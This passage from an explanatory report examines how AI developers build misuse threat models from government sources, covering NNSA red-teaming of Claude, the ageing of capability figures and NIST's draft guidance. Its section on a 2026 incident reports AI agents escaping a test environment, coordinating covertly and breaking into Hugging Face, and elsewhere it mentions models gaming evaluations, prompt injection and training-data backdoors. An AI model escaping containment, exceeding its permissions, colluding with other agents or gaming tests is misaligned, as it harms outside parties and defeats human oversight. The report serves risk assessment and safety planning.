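However, some useful detail is safe to publish. The 2026 edition includes a diagram of how someone might develop a biological weapon, marking the tasks that general-purpose AI or specialised biological tools could help with. The diagram shows developers which tasks to look at without explaining how to do them. The edition also cites statistics that would not help an attacker carry out a procedure. They come from a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of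 those were fully open source.

### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It has tested models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic's system cards date the formal partnership to February 2024, but its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* dates it to April. The agreement may date from February, since Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that testing began in April.

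NNSA's experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it produce information someone could misuse, for example to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

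NNSA has described its role mostly in brief statements to reporters. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes the agency's wider task but doesn't mention Anthropic. Biden's October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* had put NNSA in charge of the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks. It also called for facilities that could run classified tests using restricted data and secret information about threats.

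After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations and the department's national laboratories developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they worked as follows:

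1. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, a figure reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, then Anthropic made changes and repeated the test.

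Anthropic published the classifier's scores on the artificial prompts. It flagged 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about nuclear weapons, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. With real users, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic identified these as harmless using another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together.

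The published scores measure only how well Anthropic can spot a suspicious conversation. NNSA's red-teaming tested how much Claude could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic doesn't publish those results and hasn't seen most of the detail, because NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Claude Opus 4.5 card.

| Information | What the public has | What Anthropic has | What NNSA has |
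|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the red-teaming | Nothing | High-level metrics and guidance | The detailed results |
| List of warning signs | A description of its purpose | The list | The list and the classified knowledge behind it |
| Classifier's performance | Scores on artificial prompts, and a few examples from real use | Those scores and its own monitoring of real use | The artificial prompts and the classifier's labels |

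Anthropic was much more open about biology. The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic said a fivefold increase would create significant additional risk, while an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Readers can question these limits or object that the groups had only 8 to 10 people. The card's nuclear section contains no score, limit or conclusion, although Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards also covered nuclear weapons.

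Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon security theatre. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. However, a model might still gather and explain unclassified material better than a search engine does. The classifier could also help Anthropic find people seeking a weapon, even if Claude's answers are useless to them. The best evidence on whether Claude's answers could be dangerous would be NNSA's results, but these are unpublished, so neither Khlaaf nor her critics can settle the matter in public.

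It is unclear whether the partnership has survived. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The order followed a dispute over military use of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). It is unclear from that statement whether NNSA would keep testing Claude for dangerous knowledge, which is different from using it for the agency's own work.

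Anthropic's thresholds have changed too. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, which cover chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who cites the nuclear partnership from an older card should check whether it is still active and which current threshold, if any, it informs.

### How developers learn more than the public

A government can brief a company's executives in private, or share secrets with employees who have security clearances. Those employees can suggest new tests but can't explain the reasons to colleagues without clearance, let alone in a public system card. An unexplained test in a system card might therefore be a response to a secret warning, or it might be there for ordinary reasons.

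Testing agreements are a more visible channel. By November 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The institute could also draw on agencies that handle secrets. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists experts from the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency among the members of the institute's TRAINS taskforce. These experts can help design a test without telling the company what secret information it is based on.

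Companies also give governments material that they don't publish. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes what its government testers received besides the models themselves:

- prototypes of new safeguards
- details of known vulnerabilities
- the specific requests that it prohibits

A public list of prohibited requests would show attackers what the company considers dangerous and which topics it has overlooked. Government testers can use the same list to find those gaps and report them privately.

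Companies sometimes receive an analysis in return. Anthropic ran no chemical risk evaluations of its own for Claude Opus 4, but it drew on analysis from UK AISI and the US institute. It names both institutes in the system card but doesn't describe their findings, so a reader can't tell how the analysis affected its safeguards.

Not every developer has this kind of access, and a small one without government contacts may have only the public documents. Two companies can therefore cite the same government assessment but have very different threat models, and the better-informed company may be unable to explain the difference. Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

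### Whether outsiders can check a secret review

Outsiders can't check a capability threshold or a release decision that depends on secret advice. The company has an interest in implying that the government is satisfied, and the government may have interests of its own, because it can be a customer as well as a tester. Anthropic launched a partnership to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies a week before it revealed the nuclear testing in November 2024. By March 2026 the government was in open conflict with the company. The public can't check whether either relationship affected NNSA's findings, though nothing suggests that it did.

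A company can also hide an embarrassing result by falsely calling it an information hazard. A government's classification decision at least comes from someone other than the company that wants to release the model.

Defenders of secrecy reply that publication would do harm, and they are clearly right about some material. A list of the nuclear questions that Claude answered well would show an attacker what to ask, and restricted data would be dangerous whoever published it. The risk of harm is a much weaker reason to hide that a review took place or who carried it out.

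Publishing the conclusion is harder. If NNSA announced that one company's model gave dangerous answers, attackers would know which model to use. If it announced only favourable conclusions, attackers could infer the same from its silence. To avoid this, NNSA and the company could agree before testing to always publish a conclusion, but only once the company has fixed any serious problem or decided not to release the model. The announcement would then cover the model with its safeguards in place.

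Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that it is a redacted version. The full version contains more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. Of these, only the information that could help attackers is an information hazard. Anthropic could improve on the notice by marking each gap with the reason for it.

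For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic withheld some sensitive results from the public but gave its outside testing partners the complete assessment. Those partners could state publicly whether the published version is a fair summary, without repeating what was removed.

For a classified review, a developer can at least name the reviewer, the model version, the question and the conclusion. Anthropic's cards name NNSA and the subject of its tests but leave out the conclusion. A fuller statement might read:

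NNSA tested the release version of this model in March for its ability to help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It concluded that the model, with the safeguards described in this card, gives no significant help beyond public sources. We have not seen the detailed results. NNSA has approved this wording.

The example is invented. Outsiders still couldn't check the result behind such a statement, but they could ask NNSA whether it had approved the wording, and a company that misrepresented the review would risk having the agency contradict it publicly.

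## How quickly an assessment goes out of date

An assessment describes AI systems as they were when its writers stopped gathering evidence. Technical progress may make some of its claims out of date before publication, while others stay true for years. A change of government can make a document obsolete in a day, as happened to some of the American guidance.

### What ages quickly and what ages slowly

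Capability figures go out of date fastest, because any new model can beat them. A claim that AI still can't do something is also easily outdated, but it becomes false all at once, when a model first does it, rather than gradually as figures do.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform, including independently carrying out projects that last several days and solving maths and science problems that require novel insight. Five months later, the UN panel credited AI with expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science, according to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026). Both statements can be true, since an expert can reason well without having a new idea, but a developer still relying on the February list by then had good reason to retest it. Bengio told Transformer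 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", when models began to show early signs of deception and cheating.

Comparisons between models also need frequent checking. In November 2025, the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. For cyber skills, the AI Security Institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then 4 to 7 months for two newer open models. A developer that justifies a release by saying attackers have no comparable open-weight model needs to know which of these estimates it is relying on.

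The kinds of attacker, their motives and the steps they take to cause harm change much more slowly. Criminals still want money, as they did before chatbots. Someone who steals data from a company still has to get into the network, find the data and take it out, even if software now does most of the work. The NCSC's attack stages from January 2024 are therefore still usable, but its grades for how much AI helps at each stage are not.

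| Kind of statement | Example | How it ages | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability figure | Agents complete half-hour coding tasks | Within months | Adjust it, then look for a newer measurement |
| Claim that a barrier holds | AI can't run a project of several days | Suddenly | Test the newest model |
| Comparison between models | Open models are less than a year behind | Within a year | Find out which models the comparison used |
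| Steps to harm | The stages of a cyberattack | Over years | Ask whether AI can skip or combine stages |
| Actors and motives | Criminals want money | Slowest | Keep the list and add new actors |

### A rule for capability figures

If a measure doubles every *d* months, its current value is 2^(*a*/*d*) times a figure that is *a* months old. A six-month-old figure is therefore half the current value if the measure doubles every six months, and a quarter of it if the measure doubles every three.

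The rule suits the time horizon, a measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's researchers record how long skilled people take to do each task in a set of software and research tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, from bug fixes that take a few minutes to features that take days to build. The researchers then run an AI agent on the same tasks and estimate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds four times in five. Task length here means the time a person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner.

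In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably complete", with an 80% success rate, some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. They gave a doubling time of seven months for task length, while the UN panel gave a range of four to seven. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the best 80% time horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May. The next table shows the time horizon the doubling rule would have predicted for that date from a 30-minute start.

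| Age counted from | Age on 8 May 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, 3 February 2026 | 3.2 months | 41 minutes | 52 minutes |
| End of the evidence, 1 December 2025 | 5.2 months | 50 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| An assumed model release, 1 August 2025 | 9.2 months | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2 hours 28 minutes |

The publication date is the easiest date to find but the worst to use, because it makes the figure look more recent than it is. The last row of the table is an assumption, but a realistic one, since a study published in November has often tested a model from the summer. Even so, every estimate in the table is too low. The actual figure was 6.2 times the old one, or about 2.6 doublings.

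Part of the rise came from METR replacing its task suite in January 2026, in an update called *Time Horizon 1.1*. Bengio and colleagues had reported that the most capable systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours (2.5 hours in another passage). On the new suite, METR gave GPT-5, a model from August 2025, a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. A correction to METR's method that March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, but even a 20% cut would leave GPT-5 at 171 minutes. So a model already on sale at the safety report's evidence cutoff scored higher than the report's best figure, though the model itself had not improved. Developers can avoid this problem by taking both the old and new values from the same edition of METR's results.

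The doubling time was also out of date. METR's January update put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. With that value, the rule gives about 1 hour 45 minutes if counted from the end of the evidence and about 4.5 hours if counted from August. The actual figure lies between the two.

UK AISI has had to revise its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles. The doubling time was eight months at first and had fallen to under five by February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, a figure that doubles every eight months grows slightly less than threefold, while one that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold. A range based on two doubling times is therefore safer than a single corrected number.

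A figure can also be older than its date suggests. According to Inc. Russia's account of a letter from UK AISI, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Outsiders who measure a model on its release day are then measuring one the company has already had for some time. If that lead is three months, it should be added to *a*. With a doubling time of five months, a public figure that is five months old is too low by a factor of two for released models and a factor of three for the models companies already have.

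### When the tests reach their ceiling

The rule fails once models can do nearly everything in the test. METR treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because its current test has too few long tasks. By May 2026, the best model's 50% time horizon had reached that limit. A much stronger later model could get a similar score, and anyone who applied the rule to the series would conclude that progress had slowed.

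Scores out of 100 have the same problem from the start, because a score of 60% can't double. Bengio and colleagues cited a survey in which experts gave even odds that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated. A model that solves nearly all the research-level problems has very probably passed 75% on the undergraduate-level ones.

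Models have already reached the ceiling of Zero Energy, a new UK AISI test that simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The test took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Because success went from never to always, the results can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and they don't distinguish between the two Astra models.

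Zero Energy is also relevant to the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the forecast may still prove right. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But a developer that dropped automated attacks from its threat model because of that forecast should add them back.

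The rule also adjusts only the measured time horizon, and a sixfold longer horizon doesn't make a model six times as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that METR's tasks leave out features of real work such as incomplete information and coordination between several agents.

### The UK's 2023 forecasts for 2025

The forecasts in Annex B ran only to 2025, so readers can now check them. The next table compares the main ones with the evidence that Bengio and colleagues gathered up to December 2025.

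| Judgement in 2023 | Evidence by the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones | They were still behind, by less than a year | Correct |
| Criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI as fast as the public | Fraudsters used cloned voices and deepfakes, but systematic data was scarce | Right direction, unknown pace |
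| Digital risks would be the most likely and have the highest impact | Criminals and state-associated groups used AI in cyber operations | Plausible, but nobody had measured the impacts on one scale |
| Political and societal risks would become as significant as digital ones | Manipulation with AI was "documented but not yet widespread" | Unconfirmed, and perhaps too high |
| Physical supply chains would almost certainly still impede sophisticated attacks | The remaining strength of material barriers was hard to assess | Not contradicted |

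No judgement in the table turned out plainly wrong, which is a good record for a paper written during such rapid change. This is partly because some judgements were vague. For example, nobody can refute a forecast about the pace of criminal adoption without counting how many criminals use AI. The judgement on open-source models was specific enough to be proved wrong, but it wasn't, so it is better evidence of the officials' skill than the others.

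The annex's six risk headings do not include some issues that mattered by 2025. AI companion apps had attracted tens of millions of users by then, and some studies linked frequent use to greater loneliness, though the evidence was early and mixed. The annex also leaves out loss of control. This was defensible in a paper about the period to 2025, because Bengio and colleagues still judged at the end of that period that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities. But a developer still using the annex in 2026 would have had no warning of later developments.

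### The 2026 report and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and moved to contain them.

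METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal the answers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

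Bengio and colleagues had foreseen several parts of this. They reported that models increasingly found loopholes in evaluations and could tell a test from real use. They also named three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control would be: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do there. This advice is still useful, since a developer that applied it to its own test environment would have asked what the agents could reach if the isolation failed.

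Later events weakened the verdict in Bengio and colleagues' report that then-current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose loss-of-control risks. They defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path" to regaining it. OpenAI regained control, so the verdict still held under that definition. But OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. An escape can still harm an outside company even if people later reverse it, and a developer that read the verdict as permission to neglect containment would have been unprepared.

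The measurements behind the report couldn't have revealed the cooperation either, because the time-horizon tasks leave out coordination between agents. Much of the report's discussion of dangerous settings concerns where people deploy AI systems, while this attack began in a test inside the developer's own systems. By October, Britain's AI Security Institute was warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerged earlier, "during AI development itself". The NCSC's three groups of attackers also don't cover the agents, which were neither criminals nor working for a state.

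### Attempts to keep up

The *International AI Safety Report* needed an update before its first full edition came out in January 2025. OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, after the writers had finished in December 2024, so Bengio added a note about them. Readers can learn from such a note that AI capabilities have advanced, but nobody had time to revise the chapters on risk to reflect the new results.

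The next remedy, the first Key Update, took nine months. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl launched it in October 2025, explaining in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could capture the pace of change. It covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological and cyber risks. Bengio described it in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* as a bridge to the next full report.

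The second Key Update followed in November and covered safeguards, with details that a threat modeller could use at once. Attackers given ten attempts at slipping hidden instructions past a model's defences succeeded about half the time, and as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger. The full edition of February 2026 brought these subjects together, although Bengio and colleagues admit that their own report is among the "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

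The UN panel works at a similar pace. It plans to follow its preliminary report with a comprehensive one in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. It can also issue shorter thematic briefs on single subjects, which would suit a developer that needs to update only one part of its threat model.

UK AISI can move faster because it tests models itself, often before release. It collects its measurements in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and publishes individual results, such as the one on open-weight models, as blog posts. In late 2026 it also began to warn ministers directly. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the four-page letter the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability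 to oversee and control them. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The letter's main concern was that companies use AI to build their next models. Inc. Russia reports that an average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The letter acknowledges that much of this evidence consists of the companies' own estimates and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. Developers can use the letter as an early reason to review their oversight of internal models, but its four pages don't describe a threat they could test for.

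### Slow reports or rolling ones

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Publishers of risk assessments face a similar choice between publishing early and waiting for stronger evidence.

Review takes time but catches mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected results from that January, and anyone who had copied the January values into a threat model would have overstated what recent models could do. A slow report also covers subjects that no quick test can measure, such as the effects of AI on jobs, and gives every company the same fixed text. If the baseline changed every few weeks, two developers could each cite an official source and still start from different assumptions, and a company could wait for the edition that suited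 it.

However, a reviewed figure can be wrong by a large factor before anyone reads it, as the time-horizon example shows. Rolling publications shorten that delay, especially if the testers see models before the public does. But a blog post usually reports one institute's tests of one or two models, and the institute depends on companies for access. Zero Energy shows that even a fast institute can take longer to build a hard test than developers take to produce a model that passes it.

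A developer can use the slow documents for actors, motives and steps to harm, and the rolling ones for capability figures and barriers. The two will sometimes disagree. If a new result suggests a model is more dangerous than the reviewed report indicates, the developer should act immediately, because it can drop the extra tests and safeguards later if the result is wrong. If the new result is reassuring, the developer should wait for others to check it before weakening any tests or safeguards. Waiting will cause some needless delays, but weakening safeguards because of a wrong result may be a permanent mistake, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

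## Building a threat model from official sources, with a worked example

Even with an up-to-date assessment, the developer still has to choose an attacker, design the tests and decide which results would be unacceptable. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 sets out a procedure for doing this. NIST hasn't finalized the guidance, but a developer can use the procedure whatever its legal status.

### NIST's seven objectives

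NIST wants developers to keep returning to all seven objectives, which roughly follow the life of a model:

1. Identify the misuse risk before training, by forecasting what the model will be able to do and writing threat profiles.
2. Plan how to manage the risk. The developer matches each worrying capability to safeguards and decides in advance what it will do if tests show that they aren't enough.
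3. Protect the model from theft. If safety depends on keeping the model secret, the developer should build it only after reducing the risk of theft sufficiently.
4. Measure the risk. Cheap automated tests come first, because they can show that a model lacks a capability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer moves on to more realistic tests. A red team, whose members play the attacker, also tries to get past the safeguards.
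5. Reduce the risk before release. The developer applies the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
6. Monitor use after release, respond to incidents, and protect outside researchers who report flaws in good faith.
7. Publish regular reports on all of this, and share threat profiles with others where that is safe.

In each threat profile, the developer breaks the attack into a chain of tasks and notes how the model could help with each one. The developer later records which tests it ran for that threat, the results, and how closely the test tasks resemble the real ones.

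NIST also suggests that developers compare their past predictions with what similar models later did. Outsiders could learn the most from this comparison, because a company that repeatedly underestimates harm has a faulty method, however careful each assessment looks.

The whole draft is about marginal risk, which depends on the attacker as well as the model. A professional laboratory that can already produce a known pathogen gains less from a model than an amateur might.

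### What the two appendices add

The chemical and biological appendix describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, a scientist with advanced training who works alone, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It divides their obstacles into technical, operational and motivational. A model can explain a laboratory method more easily than it can obtain equipment. It might also make a project seem manageable to someone who would otherwise have given up.

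NIST recommends that participants in uplift studies have the same level of expertise as the attacker in the threat profile, and that researchers look closely at the best performers as well as the average. If a model helps two people in fifty a great deal and the others hardly at all, the average gain will be small even though those two could be dangerous.

The cyber appendix describes three ways a model can increase harm. Automation lets the same attackers carry out more attacks, attainment makes each attack more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people attempt one. In NIST's example of automation, a model takes over a task that uses 20% of an attacker's time, so the attacker can carry out 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks. The marginal risk is then 0.25 times the existing harm from that kind of attack.

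NIST warns that the true effect could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because cheaper attacks could attract more attackers. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood instead.

Neither appendix describes many threats. The chemical and biological appendix lists three broad scenarios, each in a single sentence, and cites the DHS report for background. The cyber appendix mostly refers developers to past attacks, government advisories and existing catalogues of attackers' techniques. NIST expects government agencies to provide much of the information about attackers. A developer that follows only this draft will have a well-designed template for a threat model with most of the content missing, so it needs a second document, such as an NCSC assessment, to fill it in.

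### What commenters criticised

Jonas Schuett and four colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, objected in comments to NIST that developers couldn't tell which models the first draft covered. At least 180 public models already met the clear parts of its definition, on size and training method, although few if any seemed to pose serious risks. NIST kept the definition in the second draft.

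Schuett and colleagues also thought that release decisions shouldn't depend on comparing an estimated risk with a risk threshold, and wanted NIST to include capability thresholds. The second draft comes closer to this by matching capabilities to safeguards, but NIST set no capability thresholds itself. NIST also did not adopt their proposal for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

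The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents and for guidance suited to both open and closed models. It also asked NIST to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second draft covers incident reporting and includes some advice on releasing model weights, but contains nothing specific about such networks.

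The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, called the second draft "a marked improvement". It particularly welcomed the advice for cloud providers, hosting platforms and others besides the original developer. But it wanted developers to consult independent experts, since employees have an interest in the outcome. It also wanted them to include social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave. CDT warned that vague documentation is of little use, and that monitoring for misuse must not become indiscriminate reading of users' conversations.

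The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) praised the new biological appendix but found no advice on how developers would learn which safeguards work. It suggested that uplift studies add groups who use the same model with different levels of protection. It also worried that developers might run dangerous experiments to confirm their test results, and wanted NIST to more firmly discourage tests on dangerous transmissible agents. The center considered the appendix's single sentence on accidental harm too little, and wanted more tests of whether general-purpose models help people misuse specialised biological models.

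The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, asked NIST to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, because autonomous agents might exceed their permissions or work together to get around controls. OpenAI's agents did both when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so this now looks like the draft's most serious gap.

### A criminal group in a company's network

The following example applies NIST's method to a scenario from the NCSC. It is general, and any number without a named source is invented.

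In January 2024, the NCSC placed organised crime in the middle of its three groups of attackers. The example uses a small criminal group that wants a ransom and can run existing attack tools but can't develop new ones.

A real case suggests the scenario is realistic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding as much as $500,000. The account originally comes from Anthropic's own investigators.

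The NCSC gives an example of a severe attack but no scale for rating severity. It calls ransomware the most pervasive cyber threat to British organisations and cites the attack on Synnovis, a National Health Service supplier. That attack had a significant effect on the public.

| Component | What the official sources provide | What the developer adds or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Organised criminals | A small group that wants a ransom and can pay for AI services |
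| Starting skill | The middle of three groups | Can run existing attack tools but can't write new ones |
| Steps to harm | Five stages, from researching the target to taking data out | Adds the ransom demand and the disruption |
| Step where AI helps | A grade for each stage, from January 2024 | Drops the old grades and tests movement through the network |
| Severity | The Synnovis attack as an example | Counts a week's disruption to an essential service as severe |
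| Likelihood | Ransomware is already the most pervasive threat | Assumes that groups will try, and estimates how often they succeed |

Because the January 2024 assessment is old, the developer keeps its attackers and attack stages but looks for newer evidence on how much AI helps them. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC said in its 2025 assessment that attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to support existing tactics, which is a reason to keep the stages.

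### What ten attempts can show

UK AISI built a simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours to complete. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to The Decoder.

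Three successes in ten is a success rate of 30%, but ten attempts are too few to pin down the underlying rate. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a range for it. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the range are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or roughly 11% to 60%. The same rate over 100 attempts would give about 22% to 40%.

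A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This doubling is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The newer version also solved a second simulation that no model had solved before, which is better evidence.

The interval covers only the luck involved in repeated attempts on one simulated network. It doesn't cover the differences between that network and real ones, which may matter more:

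- The network was small and nobody was defending it. In a real company, a clumsy attempt could raise the alarm and end the attack.
- The model started with access to the network, so the test didn't measure whether it could get in.
- The model worked alone. A criminal group could correct its mistakes, or might make new ones.
- Testers gave the model a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that it processes, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A group with more money might do better.

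The first two omissions make the test easier than a real attack, while the budget limit may cause the test to understate what a model can do, so there is no reliable way to convert 30% into a real success rate. However, the test shows that a model could do much of the work inside a network without help, which casts doubt on the NCSC's January 2024 grade for novices at that stage.

### The comparison without the model

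The 20-hour estimate gives a rough comparison with a human expert, but the developer also needs to know how often the criminal group would succeed with its current tools. Recent crime statistics can't serve as an AI-free baseline. The NCSC warned in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, so newer figures probably include attacks that used it. The most direct way to get a baseline is to give some test participants the usual attack tools but no AI.

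The estimate of how much harm a model adds depends on what the model is compared with, as an example using NIST's three effects shows. Suppose a new model lets each group carry out 25% more attacks, raises their success rate from 20% to 30%, and increases the number of groups by 10%. If the damage from each successful attack stays the same, total harm is 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.1, or about 2.06 times the level without AI. The model therefore adds about 1.06 times the original harm.

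Suppose criminals can already download an older model that saves the same amount of time, raises the success rate to 25% and brings in no new groups. Harm has then already risen to about 1.56 times the original level (1.25 × 1.25). The new model adds only 0.5 times the original harm, less than half the first estimate. A developer should publish both figures.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI reports that sceptics doubted the alarm about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 had scored similarly on cyber tests and no catastrophe had followed its launch. Equal scores are a good argument that one model adds little risk beyond the other's, but they don't show that either is safe. Safeguards may have prevented a catastrophe, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the model.

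### Setting the threshold

Jackson and colleagues reviewed AI companies' cyber thresholds and found that they are typically not grounded in specific threat models. Amazon's threshold is one of the closest to this example because it describes a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks. But it covers finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities rather than moving through a network, and it requires "material uplift" without giving a number, so copying it would not give the example a usable threshold.

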